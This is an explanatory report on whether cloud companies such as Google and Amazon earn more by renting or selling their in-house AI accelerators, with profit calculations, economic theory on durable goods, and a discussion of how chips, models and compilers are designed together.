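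Renting also lets the owner put its chips to a different use later. When a rental contract ends, Google can use the TPUs to train its next model, but it cannot take back a system it has sold. This flexibility is most valuable when replacements are hard to get. Amazon has less of it with chips under its five-year contracts, which cover most of the chips' working life.

At Amazon, the competition for chips is more between customers who rent them and those who would buy them than between Amazon's own models and outside customers, since customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3 by April. Jassy wrote that month that new capacity had sold out almost at once, according to Сизов (2026), in *Amazon сподівається кинути виклик Nvidia, продаючи свої чіпи штучного інтелекту*. The article gives this as one reason AWS had not sold its chips, along with the money it earns from storage, security and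 other services that renters use.

In December 2025 Amazon moved its chip unit, Annapurna Labs, out of AWS and into an organization under DeSantis, who reports to Jassy. The head of AWS can therefore no longer decide alone to keep every Trainium chip for the cloud. Xie and colleagues note that the unit now has its own profit and loss, which gives it a reason to look for outside customers.

### Why scarcity alone does not explain the renting

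*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia also still faced shortages of advanced wafers and CoWoS packaging in July 2026. Nvidia nevertheless sells almost all its accelerators and keeps the rest for its own research and services. AMD, which has a much smaller share of packaging, also sells its accelerators.

Scarcity discourages a company from selling its chips only when the company also has a large use for them. In a shortage, Nvidia has to decide which customers must wait, whereas Google has to choose between its customers and its own engineers, who are competing with some of those customers to build the best models. A company in Google's position can still choose to sell. Huawei does, even though American export controls restrict how many accelerators it can have made.

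The timing is also evidence against scarcity as the original reason for renting rather than selling. Google began renting out TPUs in 2018, years before the AI boom made packaging and HBM scarce, and could presumably have ordered more chips to sell. It made its first deliveries to customers' data centers in 2026, when nearly every input was in short supply. By then, outside buyers were more eager for TPUs because they could not get enough GPUs. Scarcity therefore seems to better explain why Google's sales are still small than why they started so late.

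### When outside orders increase supply

Chip supply can change over several years, although the argument so far treats it as fixed. Outside orders can help a hyperscaler obtain more manufacturing capacity than it could justify for its own use. When Anthropic orders TPUs and arranges data centers for them, TSMC can confirm with a second company that the demand exists. Chiam and colleagues attribute the large increase in 2026 TPU production partly to orders from Anthropic and other outside customers. Some of the chips Google sells are therefore additional, so it does not have to take all of them from its own teams.

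Outside orders also reduce Google's risk in reserving capacity, because it can offer buyers any systems it turns out not to need. Without buyers, it must reserve cautiously or risk owning idle machines.

Larger volume also lowers the cost of each chip, but probably not by much. If a design costs $600 million regardless of volume, the design cost per chip is $600 when the company makes one million chips and $400 when outside orders raise production to 1.5 million. That $200 saving is small for an accelerator that costs thousands of dollars to make, and most of the component cost is HBM, which the company must buy for every chip. A larger customer may get better prices from suppliers, but they have little reason to offer discounts in a shortage. The stronger claim on scarce capacity is likely to matter more than the lower unit cost.

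These benefits will take time because, until new factories open, TSMC can supply extra wafers to Google or Amazon mostly by supplying fewer to other customers. Amazon plans to begin sales in late 2027. According to Xie and colleagues, the first systems will use Trainium3, a 3-nanometer chip, and TSMC expects to have two more 3-nanometer factories in production by then. Amazon has not said that the new factories are why it chose that date, and the extra wafers will help only if it can also get the HBM and packaging to go with them.

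## What a chip earns when it is rented and when it is sold

Amazon can sell a finished Trainium3 as part of a system, or keep the chip and rent it out. If it sells, it receives the price once and then has to support the buyer. Renting brings in money for several years, but Amazon also has to supply the building, electricity and technicians. Which earns more depends on a handful of prices, only some of which are public.

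### The calculation

The profit on a sale is the price minus two costs:

sale profit = S − C − G

S is the sale price per chip, C is the cost of producing it, and G is the cost of supporting the buyer, for example with installation and repairs.

Rent arrives year by year. In one year a chip brings in

yearly cash = 8,760 · u · p − o

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, u is utilization (the share of those hours that a customer pays for), p is the hourly price and o is the yearly operating cost. The owner discounts each year's cash because money that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in one year counts as 91 cents today, and a dollar due in four years as 68 cents. The profit is then

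rental profit = discounted sum of yearly cash − C − D

where D is the chip's share of the money the owner spent on the data center.

The values below are assumptions for a single chip. Only the sale price rests on a published estimate.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale price (S) | $22,500 |
| Production cost (C) | $10,000 |
| Support for the buyer (G) | $2,500 |
| Hourly rental price (p) | $2 |
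| Utilization (u) | 0.8 |
| Yearly operating cost (o) | $4,000 |
| Share of data center capital (D) | $12,000 |
| Rental period and discount rate | Four years at 10% |

Selling the chip earns $22,500 − $10,000 − $2,500 = $10,000. Renting it out at $2 an hour for 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year brings in $14,016, or $10,016 after operating costs. Four years of that cash are worth about $31,750 today. Subtracting $22,000 for the chip and its share of the data center leaves about $9,750, so renting earns nearly as much as selling.

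Production cost appears in both formulas, so once the company has decided to make the chip, that cost doesn't affect the choice between selling and renting. The owner should sell if S − G is larger than the discounted rent minus D. In the example, the first amount is $20,000 and the second is $19,750, so the owner should sell.

### Replacing assumptions with published figures

SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 is priced at $20,000 to $25,000 and Nvidia's GB200 at about $53,000, according to TechSpot. At those Trainium3 prices, the profit on each chip sold is $7,500 to $12,500.

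The two prices probably cover different amounts of hardware. In *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*, Deutscher (2026) explains that a GB200, or Grace Blackwell, combines two GPUs and a host processor. If the $53,000 is for the whole unit, it comes to $26,500 per GPU, not much more than a Trainium3. Deutscher also cites a higher estimate of $60,000 to $70,000 per unit from Modal, an AI infrastructure provider.

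A buyer cares more about the work a chip does per dollar. Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's newer GB300 in SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. That gives Amazon some room to raise Trainium3's price, but many buyers would expect a discount because they would first have to adapt their software.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

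| Change | Sale profit | Rental profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $9,750 |
| Sale price of $20,000 | $7,500 | $9,750 |
| Sale price of $25,000 | $12,500 | $9,750 |
| Utilization of 0.7 | $10,000 | $4,200 |
| Utilization of 0.9 | $10,000 | $15,300 |
| Discount rate of 15% | $10,000 | $6,600 |
| Rental for five years | $10,000 | $15,970 |
| Rental for six years | $10,000 | $21,620 |
| Hourly price falls by 20% each year | $10,000 | −$1,030 |

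Amazon's five-year contracts make the longer periods more realistic. A fifth year adds more than $6,000 to the rental profit because the owner has already paid for the chip and the building.

That result depends on the rent staying steady. If newer chips push the hourly price down by 20% a year, renting loses money. Long contracts protect Amazon from this because the price in a signed agreement applies for its whole term, as Jassy said in July, according to StatementDog's transcript. But the same contracts expose Amazon to rising costs on machines it has promised but not yet bought. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from about $200 billion to $220 billion because of expensive memory.

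It is harder to decide how much of the data center's capital cost to charge to each chip. Jassy expects a data center to last more than 30 years and house five or six generations of servers, so if $12,000 is the full cost of one chip's place in the building, the first chip should not be charged for all of it. Spreading that cost into equal annual payments over 30 years at a 10% discount rate gives about $1,270 a year, which has a present value of about $4,000 over a four-year rental. The rental profit would then be about $17,700, far more than the profit on a sale.

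However, the assumed rent may be too high, judging by another of Jassy's figures. He said Amazon's servers and networking equipment take a little less than three years on average to earn back their cost, while the chip in the example earns back its own cost and its share of the building in 2.2 years. But Amazon's average includes Nvidia GPUs, which carry Nvidia's markup, and a chip Amazon designed itself should pay for itself sooner.

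Amazon has not disclosed what its largest customers pay per hour or what a Trainium3 costs to make, so outsiders cannot calculate the profit from renting or selling the chip. Renting probably earns more per chip under a full five-year contract at a fixed price. Selling becomes attractive if the owner expects idle machines or falling rents.

### What design partners take

The cloud company's production cost includes its design partner's profit. If a chip costs $6,000 to manufacture and package, and the partner wants a 40% gross margin, the partner charges $6,000 ÷ 0.6 = $10,000. The extra $4,000 pays for the partner's engineering, circuits and profit.

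Broadcom, Google's main partner, does not publish its margin on TPUs. In December 2025 it reported a gross margin of about 78% for the whole company and told investors to expect about one percentage point less in the next quarter because AI products were becoming a larger part of its sales. Its margin on accelerators is therefore lower than 78%, though probably still large. Amazon does more of the design work itself, at Annapurna Labs, and orders some of its packaging directly, so it likely pays its partners a smaller share.

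These payments reduce the profit from a sale and from a rental by the same amount, so they favor neither. They matter more when the partner also makes the sale, as Broadcom did with Anthropic's TPU racks. Google might then earn much less than S − C − G on each chip, while it keeps the whole rental profit on a TPU it rents out.

Designing its own chips also saves a company money on the machines it keeps. Amazon expects Trainium to cut its capital spending by tens of billions of dollars a year once it is in use at scale, and to add several percentage points to its operating margin compared with running inference on other companies' chips. Amazon passes some of the savings on to customers, and those who used Trainium and Graviton saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's figure in 鲍's account of the October call.

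### When chips run short and when power runs short

Comparing profit per chip is enough to decide between renting and selling only if chips are the scarce input. Suppose a company can get 100,000 accelerators and has room and power for 150,000. Renting them all out on five-year contracts earns about $1.6 billion, and selling them all earns $1 billion. Each chip it sells instead of renting out reduces its profit by about $6,000. The real loss is larger, because the company has already paid for the space that would stand empty.

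If the company can instead get 150,000 accelerators but has power for only 100,000, it can rent out 100,000 and sell the other 50,000 to customers who have their own power. The sales add $500 million, even though renting still earns more per chip. If the company didn't sell those 50,000 chips, they would sit in a warehouse and lose about a fifth of their useful life each year.

In 2025, power limited cloud companies more than chips did. On Amazon's October call, Jassy said power was the bottleneck and that the shortage might later shift to chips, according to VectorShift's summary. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. Amazon added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total capacity from the 2025 level by the end of 2027.

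A year later, judging by DeSantis's remark about TSMC, the shortage at Amazon had shifted to chips. Graviton was in short supply as well as Trainium. Two large customers each asked to reserve all of Amazon's Graviton capacity for 2026, and Jassy wrote that Amazon could not agree because other customers needed it.

Anthropic's TPU purchase fits the case in which power is scarce. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which SemiAnalysis named as hosts of the racks, had secured large power connections for mining Bitcoin. Google could place TPUs there without using its own power. It could also have rented those buildings and kept the chips, but then it would have had to pay for everything up front.

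During a chip shortage, Amazon would usually lose money by selling a Trainium and buying an Nvidia GPU to serve the tenant instead. Customers choose Trainium because it does the same work for less money, so the replacement would cost Amazon more than the sale brought in. The swap makes sense mainly for tenants who want Nvidia's chips anyway.

### Would sales take customers away from the cloud?

A customer that buys accelerators may stop renting them and may also buy fewer of the cloud company's other services. Jassy has written that customers want inference to run close to their data and applications, and that they use more of AWS's other services as their use of AI grows. In July he added that agents and some kinds of training rely heavily on ordinary processors, which AWS also rents out. The rental calculation should therefore include the profit from these other services. If that profit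 is $1,000 a year per accelerator, again an assumption, four years of it adds about $3,170.

Asked in June 2026 whether selling Trainium outside AWS would take business from the cloud, DeSantis said he was not concerned because AI computing was still in such short supply (Cailian Press, 2026, *亚马逊高管证实洽售自研AI芯片*). He also said that European calls for less dependence on American technology had not yet affected AWS.

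The shortage supports part of his answer. By October, AWS had $578 billion in signed but undelivered business, Bao reports, and in July Jassy said that customers had reserved most of the capacity planned for 2027. If one customer buys a system and stops renting, another will take its place, so sales are unlikely to leave AWS with idle machines.

But a shortage of chips also means that every accelerator Amazon sells is one it could have rented to somebody else. Amazon gives up that rent whether the buyer was an AWS customer or a European bank that would never have used an American cloud. DeSantis's argument shows only that Amazon would still have enough customers to rent to.

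Once chips are plentiful, the identity of the buyer matters. Amazon can then make an extra chip for each sale, and it loses rent only from buyers who would otherwise have been tenants. Let q be the share of such buyers. Selling pays as long as

S − C − G > q · (rental profit + profit from other services)

With the four-year figures, the condition becomes $10,000 > q × $12,920, so selling chips raises total profit if fewer than about 77% of buyers would otherwise have rented from AWS. Selling to banks and governments that insist on their own data centers would keep q low, while selling to an AI lab that already rents hundreds of thousands of accelerators would raise it.

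### Jassy's $50 billion

Jassy estimated that a stand-alone chip business would bring in $50 billion a year, compared with actual revenue of more than $20 billion, if it sold every chip Amazon makes in a year. The difference does not mean that Amazon gives up $30 billion a year by renting, because Amazon would record the full price of a sale on delivery but records rent as it comes in. If Amazon delivers the example's chip on July 1, selling it adds $22,500 to that year's revenue and renting it adds only about $7,000, but the rental brings in $56,000 over four years.

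Most chips in a fast-growing fleet are new, so rental revenue lags behind what selling them would have brought in. If Amazon installed the same number of chips every year, it would eventually collect rent on four years' worth at once, and rental revenue would be about two and a half times sales revenue. The gap in Jassy's numbers therefore mainly reflects how fast the business is growing. The $20 billion also depends on how Amazon divides the rent for a machine between the chip and everything else in it, which Jassy did not explain.

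### The pull of cash paid up front

A company that rents out its chips must spend a lot of money before it earns any back. Jassy said Amazon starts spending on a data center about two years before it can install servers there, and buys the servers a few months before they go into use. At 10% annual interest, a two-year delay raises the cost of the building in the example from $12,000 to $14,520 and lowers the rental profit to about $7,200.

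Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its spending on property and equipment, fell from $14.8 billion in the 12 months to September 2025 to minus $42.4 billion in the following 12 months. AWS itself was very profitable, with operating income of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion in the quarter to September 2026. That income does not reflect the full strain on cash, because Amazon pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over the server's useful life in its accounts.

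*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published these results, and that Alphabet, which spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the same quarter, also used up more cash. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026.

Selling brings in cash much sooner than renting. In the example, renting out 100,000 chips requires $2.2 billion before the first payment arrives, while selling them brings in $1 billion after costs. The $3.2 billion difference equals about 8% of Amazon's yearly cash outflow. Selling also earns more on each dollar invested. A chip that cost $10,000 to make earns a $10,000 profit within months when sold, whereas renting it out earns about 29% a year on $22,000. A company that can borrow freely at 10% should compare total profits, which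 are nearly equal, but a company short of cash should sell.

Amazon has other ways to raise money, though. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that it planned to transfer about $8 billion worth of chips to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to carry out one deal, and then lease them back. The vehicle would sell debt and a 10% stake to outside investors. The chips are Nvidia's Grace Blackwell accelerators, not Trainium, and they would stay in the five Amazon data centers where they already run. Deutscher calculates from Modal's price estimate that the deal would cover 114,000 to 133,000 chips. Amazon was still talking to possible investors at the time of the report.

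If the deal goes through, Amazon will get cash now, pay rent later and still be able to rent the machines to its own customers. It could do the same with Trainium. A need for cash is therefore a reason to sell chips, but the buyer can be an investor who has no use for them. Selling to a user makes more sense when the user also supplies its own power, which investors do not.

### Durable goods and IBM's leased machines

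Economists have found another reason for a powerful supplier to rent out a product that lasts. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), Ronald Coase imagined one person who owns all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell some of it at a high price and hold back the rest, but after the first sale can earn more by selling another part for less, and then another. Buyers foresee this and wait instead of paying the high price. Renting solves the problem because an owner who rents out more land lowers the rent on all of it and bears the loss.

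Jeremy Bulow analyzed a version with two periods in *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982). For example, suppose that a machine costs nothing to make and lasts two years, that 100 − r customers want one at a yearly rent of r dollars, and that nobody discounts the future. A company that rents out the machines earns the most by charging $50 a year. It rents out 50 machines and earns $2,500 a year, or $5,000 over the two years.

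A company that sells has to start from the second year. If it sold q machines in the first, it will do best to sell (100 − q)/2 more, at a price of (100 − q)/2 dollars. A first-year buyer gets a year's use worth 100 − q and can then resell the machine for (100 − q)/2, so it will pay 1.5 × (100 − q). The company's total revenue is

1.5 · q · (100 − q) + (100 − q)²/4

and this is highest when q is 40. The company sells 40 machines at $90 and then 30 at $30, and earns $4,500, or 10% less than by renting. It could earn the full $5,000 from sales only if it could make a binding promise to sell 50 machines and then stop.

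In the classic case, IBM leased its punched-card machines for decades and refused to sell them. The US Justice Department sued in 1952, alleging that IBM had a monopoly and owned more than 90% of the country's tabulating machines. In a 1956 consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, IBM agreed to offer its machines for sale on terms comparable to its leases and to supply parts and repair information to outsiders. In the 1960s, leasing companies bought IBM computers and rented them out for less than IBM charged.

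IBM's reluctance to sell fits the theory, but IBM also had other reasons to lease. Leasing let IBM control repairs, and lessees had to buy its punched cards, so IBM earned more from those who used their machines the most. Renting accelerators by the hour has a similar effect, since heavy users pay more.

The theory explains little about today's accelerators. Amazon and Google are not monopolists, and a buyer who dislikes their prices can go to Nvidia. Unlike land, which lasts forever, a Trainium lasts five or six years and faces a better successor well before that. The less time a product lasts, the less a buyer gains by waiting for a lower price, and the smaller the difference between selling and renting. A shortage of chips weakens the effect further, because buyers know that the supplier cannot flood the market next year. Amazon's five-year leases are also almost sales, so it has given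 up most of the control over supply that Coase's owner keeps by renting.

The aftermath of the decree is more relevant because AWS could face the same kind of competition that IBM faced from leasing companies. A company that buys Trainium systems could rent them out, unless the sales contract forbids it. Google has accepted such competition without a court order by letting Oracle offer TPUs in its own cloud from 2027.

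## How chips, models and software are designed together

Google designed its TPUs partly around its Gemini models. When Oracle begins to offer TPUs in 2027, its customers will run their own models on them. Designing chips, models and software together makes a chip faster and cheaper for the work its designers had in mind, but it could also make the chip less useful to everyone else, which would give the owner another reason not to sell it.

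### The design cycle

Co-design is a cycle because engineers use what they learn from running one chip to design the next. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to design, manufacture and deploy an accelerator at two to three years. The stages overlap. Companies rarely publish how long each stage takes, so the times below are rough industry norms.

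| Stage | What engineers do | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Record which operations take up the most time in current models, and where chips wait for data | Continuous, with a few months of analysis before each design |
| Forecast | Estimate the size, structure and number formats of models two or three years ahead | A few months, with revisions until the design is final |
| Simulate | Run the expected models on software versions of many candidate chips | 6 to 12 months |
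| Design | Fix the number formats and the balance of arithmetic to memory, then complete the logic and layout | 12 to 18 months |
| Write the compiler | Translate models for a chip that exists only in simulation | 1 to 2 years, alongside the design work |
| Manufacture and test | Make, package and debug the first chips | 5 to 8 months |
| Deploy | Install systems in large numbers | 3 to 12 months |
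| Adapt | Reshape models to suit the chip, and pass new measurements to the designers of the next one | The chip's whole working life |

A simple chip can take less time. Google started work on the first TPU, which could only do inference, in late 2013 and had it in manufacture by late 2014 (Jouppi, 2025, *Architectures for the AI Era*). Google then decided to build a training chip, TPU v2, and deployed it about two and a half years later.

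Forecasting is probably the riskiest stage. In 2016, the simple neural networks that Google used for tasks such as ranking search results and advertisements made up 61% of the work on its TPUs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reached 21% of Google's production work 15 months after its publication, Jouppi and colleagues report, and accounts for 74% of the work on training TPUs in 2026. Fifteen months is about half a design cycle, so if engineers had begun a chip before the Transformer appeared, the mix of work would have been very different by the time the chip went into service.

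The compiler is also still unfinished when the chip arrives. According to a 2021 Google paper excerpted in CSDN's *TPUv4/4i*, much of a compiler's progress comes after the hardware is available, because compiler developers can then measure how long code takes to run on it.

### The roofline rule

Engineers use the roofline rule to balance arithmetic against memory. A chip cannot calculate faster than its circuits allow, and it cannot calculate with data that has not arrived. Its attainable speed is therefore

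attainable speed = min(P, W · I)

where P is the peak number of operations per second, W is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads. On a graph of speed against I, the line rises and then turns flat at P, like a roof. The bend is at I = P/W. Below that point, extra arithmetic circuits make no difference, and above it, extra memory bandwidth makes none.

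In a language model, I depends mainly on how many tokens the chip processes together, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains. The chip performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight and each token. With B tokens it performs 2B operations per weight but reads the weight only once. If a weight takes up s bytes, then

I ≈ 2B/s

When each weight takes 16 bits, or two bytes, the number of operations per byte read (I) equals the number of tokens processed together (B). Google's older TPU v5e performs 197 trillion operations a second and reads 820 gigabytes a second, so it must process about 240 tokens together to reach its peak speed.

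With four-bit weights, s is half a byte and I is about 4B. The next table applies the rule to Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i, with speeds in trillions of operations per second. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists the 8t's four-bit peak as 12,600 trillion operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 6,528 gigabytes per second. The 8i has a lower peak, at 10,100 trillion operations per second, but more bandwidth, at 8,601 gigabytes per second.

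| Work | Tokens together (B) | Operations per byte (I) | Speed on 8t | Speed on 8i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text for one user | 1 | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Generating text for 64 users | 64 | 256 | 1,670 | 2,200 |
| Training on 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | 16,384 | 12,600 | 10,100 |

The 8t is 25% faster at training, and the 8i is 32% faster at generating text. A chip easily reaches its peak speed in training because the text already exists, so it can process thousands of tokens together. When generating text, it usually gets only one token per user at a time, and even with 64 users the 8i runs at 22% of its peak.

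The calculation leaves out token data and stored conversations, which the chip must also read. It also assumes four-bit arithmetic throughout, while real training mixes several number formats. Correcting these simplifications would change the calculated speeds, but training would still need far more arithmetic per byte than text generation.

### Lessons from the early TPUs

TPU v2 introduced a number format, BF16, that began as a way to save storage in Google's software. Jouppi recounts that Google's programs calculated with 32-bit numbers but stored only the upper 16 bits, and models still trained well. BF16 uses eight bits for the exponent, which sets the range of possible values, and seven for the fraction, which sets the precision. The standard 16-bit format has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, so it cannot represent some of the very large and very small values that occur in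 training. TPU v2's designers built circuits that multiplied BF16 numbers and added the products at 32 bits. Model teams could then move their work from GPUs to TPUs and get the same results.

The short fraction also made multipliers smaller, because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length, counting one implied leading bit. The squares are 8² = 64 for BF16 and 11² = 121 for the standard format, so a BF16 multiplier needs about half the area.

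Google's engineers also corrected a mistake in the first TPU, whose ordinary memory could not deliver data fast enough for its processing units. They gave TPU v2 high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and increased the bandwidth 30-fold.

Google's TPU design team had limited staff and money, so it divided its goals into those where the chip had to be outstanding, such as speed and a short development time, and those where it only had to work, according to The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*. The designers left out caches, the circuits that automatically keep recently used data close to the processor, and let the compiler decide which data to keep nearby. This simplified the hardware but required them to coordinate closely with the compiler's writers. For TPU v3, the team kept TPU v2's manufacturing process and most of its design, doubled the number of matrix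 units, raised the clock speed from 700 to 940 megahertz, and connected 1,024 chips instead of 256.

Google limited the risk of one forecast by using a small specialized unit, the SparseCore, which takes up about 5% of a TPU's area and power. Google built it for recommendation models, which look up many small pieces of data scattered across memory. Their share of the TPU workload fell from 61% in 2016 to about 25% in 2022. Engineers then found that SparseCores could also exchange data between chips while the main cores calculate.

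### Two chips in one generation

ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that before the 8i, Google roughly alternated between designing chips for training and chips for inference. In the eighth generation, it designed both at once. A chip for both jobs has circuits that sit idle during one job or the other but still take up area and part of the power budget. Google also split the designs because it had expected several years earlier that inference demand would rise as customers put large models into service.

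The 8i also has three times as much SRAM as the 8t and a third more HBM. The 8t keeps the SparseCores, while the 8i replaces them with a Collectives Acceleration Engine, which combines results from many cores. Generating each token requires many short exchanges of data, and the new unit cuts the on-chip delay in each by up to a factor of five. The two chips connect to neighboring chips differently, because training depends more on total data flow and inference more on short delays.

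Google designed both chips with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. For example, it set the bandwidth of the 8t's scale-out network based on how training a trillion-weight model is split across chips.

Because of the split, Google must design two chips and decide well in advance how many of each to order. It can tolerate some error in those numbers because both chips can do both jobs. The 8t reads memory 76% as fast as the 8i, and the 8i has 80% of the 8t's peak arithmetic. By the roofline rule, a job on the wrong chip therefore runs about a quarter or a fifth slower, though the differences in SRAM and networks probably slow it further.

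### Amazon's customers and Microsoft's services

Amazon designed its Graviton chips using years of data from its own websites and databases, and from helping customers tune their programs. In September 2026 Peter DeSantis called such records "the right way to optimize a chip and a system, not microbenchmarks", according to Amazon (2026). Microbenchmarks are short test programs that each measure one operation, so a chip can do well on them and still be slow at real work.

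Amazon relied partly on outside AI developers to learn what its AI chips needed to do. Its first AI chip, Inferentia, suited the models of 2018 to 2021, but large language models needed something different. DeSantis said that working closely with leading AI customers and doing more internal research helped Amazon understand what these models required. Anthropic was probably one of those customers. Amazon used what it learned to design Trainium2 and Trainium3 and to plan Trainium4.

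DeSantis described one workload limited by power, another by memory bandwidth and a third by memory capacity. Amazon has invested heavily in Trainium's memory bandwidth, both in total and per dollar. DeSantis expects inference to take up most AI computing. He also expects more chips suited to particular workloads, though not one for every workload. Amazon has already taken a step in that direction by pairing Trainium3 with a separate chip for decode.

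Microsoft has a narrower target for Maia 300, which doesn't have to be good at training. Its designers can also study the services that already run on Maia 200. *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026) presents the chip as a way to make advanced AI more accessible and affordable, which fits a design meant to lower the cost of serving models.

Microsoft serves OpenAI's models as well as its own, so it cannot fit Maia closely to a single model family. That may be one reason Maia 300 has a flexible network. Models differ in how much traffic they send within and between racks, and a wrong forecast of that traffic matters less if the network can adjust.

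### What the cycle requires

Chip designers need access to real workloads. A cloud company can measure power use, idle time and failures in its own data centers, but after selling chips it depends on buyers to share those measurements. Amazon's Trainium chips have a profiler that records detailed data from working systems without disturbing them. Amazon offers the profiler to customers so they can tune their own models, but a bank or an AI lab that owned its Trainium systems might keep the results to itself. Selling could therefore leave Amazon with less information for its next design, although buyers who want a better chip have a reason to share their data.

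Designing hardware and software together also requires someone with authority over every layer. Leaving out caches saves work for the chip designers but creates work for the compiler team, and a manager must be able to decide that the trade is worthwhile. At Amazon, DeSantis has authority over both chips and models. Jouppi and colleagues argue that co-design within a single organization lets Google have models tuned for a new TPU as soon as it appears, while outside developers cannot start tuning theirs until its release.

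Investing in a new chip is safer when it will have a large, stable user. Google trains and serves Gemini on TPUs, so even before a new TPU exists, the company can count on using it in large numbers. Its workload has also become easier to predict, because Transformers made up about 60% of it in 2022 and their share has grown since.

Finally, the company must be able to afford a wrong forecast. Suppose it makes a million chips at $10,000 each, and a poor balance between arithmetic and memory makes them 20% slower than a better design. It then needs 250,000 more chips to do the planned work. Those cost $2.5 billion, about four times the $600 million assumed earlier for the whole design.

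The risk grows with specialization. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that a specialized circuit is worthwhile only while the operation it speeds up remains a large and stable share of useful computation. If a circuit makes an operation s times faster, and that operation takes up a share f of the running time, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A circuit that does half of a program's work ten times faster speeds up the whole program by a factor of 1.82. If models change so that the circuit handles only a tenth of the work, the factor falls to 1.10. Google limited this risk by devoting the core of the TPU to matrix multiplication, which almost all neural networks need.

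### Running an outsider's model

A model from another developer may not fit the sizes that a chip handles best. The matrix units in Google's Trillium and Ironwood TPUs work on blocks of 256 by 256 numbers. According to *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, a guide to Google's reference training software MaxText, using blocks of 128 by 128 instead halves the efficiency. Many open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, use a size of 128 in their attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

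Developers who train a model from scratch can shape it to suit the chip, which a company running a finished model can't do. In one example from MaxText's guide, engineers made the layers of a 700-billion-weight model wider and reduced their number from 72 to 56. The model then used 49.8% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, up from 43.1%, so the same chips did about 16% more work. The guide covers only speed, though, and the wider model may learn better or worse.

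The 8i's SRAM is another example. Google sized it for its own models, but models differ greatly in how much data they store for a conversation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, stores about 70 kilobytes per token and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model about 516. The 384 megabytes of SRAM on one 8i could hold about 5,500 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 but only about 740 for Llama. Operators can spread a conversation over many chips, but Llama would still have to use the slower HBM much sooner.

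*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes how engineers spent hundreds of hours adapting Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, to Ironwood. One difficulty was that the model's attention layers keep two sets of stored data, while the software treated four Ironwood chips as eight devices. Splitting the data across all eight meant copying each set to four devices. For heavy use, the engineers instead gave each device its own group of users and both sets of data for those users.

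After this work, Ironwood delivered about 50% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200 in SemiAnalysis's test at 20 tokens per second per user. At 100 tokens per second, its cost per token was 19% lower. Both chips used eight-bit numbers. Nvidia still leads when its chips use four-bit numbers, which Ironwood does not support directly, though Ibarra and colleagues note that four-bit numbers reduce answer quality. Google's own teams have run prefill and decode on separate groups of TPUs for years, but the version for outside users was still unfinished in September 2026.

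An outsider can therefore get good results from a TPU, but somebody has to adapt the model. At an assumed $200 an hour, 500 hours of engineering would cost $100,000. That is negligible for a buyer as large as Anthropic, but it could put off a university that needs a few dozen chips. For Qwen3.5, Google did much of the work itself, which will benefit other users of the model.

### Nvidia and DeepSeek

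Co-design does not prevent a company from selling its chips. Nvidia, whose business depends almost entirely on chip sales, designs GPUs, networks and software together, a practice it calls "extreme co-design", and also trains its own AI models. Zhao and colleagues praise its Blackwell GPUs for directly supporting microscaling, in which small groups of low-precision numbers share a scale factor. Microscaling helps a model keep its accuracy when it calculates with fewer bits.

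Nvidia has to design for many customers, and some of them pay for circuits they don't use. Like the 8i's new unit, hardware that Nvidia has long offered speeds up the exchange and combination of data between chips. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that it is unclear how many customers use Nvidia's version, and that Google's internal teams are better placed to use such hardware than typical developers. A company can therefore get more out of its own chip than a buyer would, but the chip could still be useful to a buyer.

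A buyer that cannot change a chip can still adapt its model to it, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. It trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between GPUs to comply with American export controls. The links inside each group of eight GPUs carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Zhao and colleagues describe an arrangement that divides 256 experts among eight groups of GPUs and sends each token to eight experts. If those experts were all in different groups, the system would send the token over the slow network between groups eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four groups. The system sends the token to each group once, then passes it on over the faster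 links within the group, so each token crosses the slow network at most four times instead of as many as eight.

The company also compressed the data that DeepSeek-V3 stores about a conversation. When a conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, the model has to read about 7 gigabytes of this data for each new token, compared with about 52 for the Llama model. An H800 would need about 2 milliseconds to read 7 gigabytes and about 15 to read 52.

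DeepSeek used eight-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic in training to make it faster. Its engineers first tried this on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, and accuracy fell by less than 0.25% relative to BF16, a 16-bit format.

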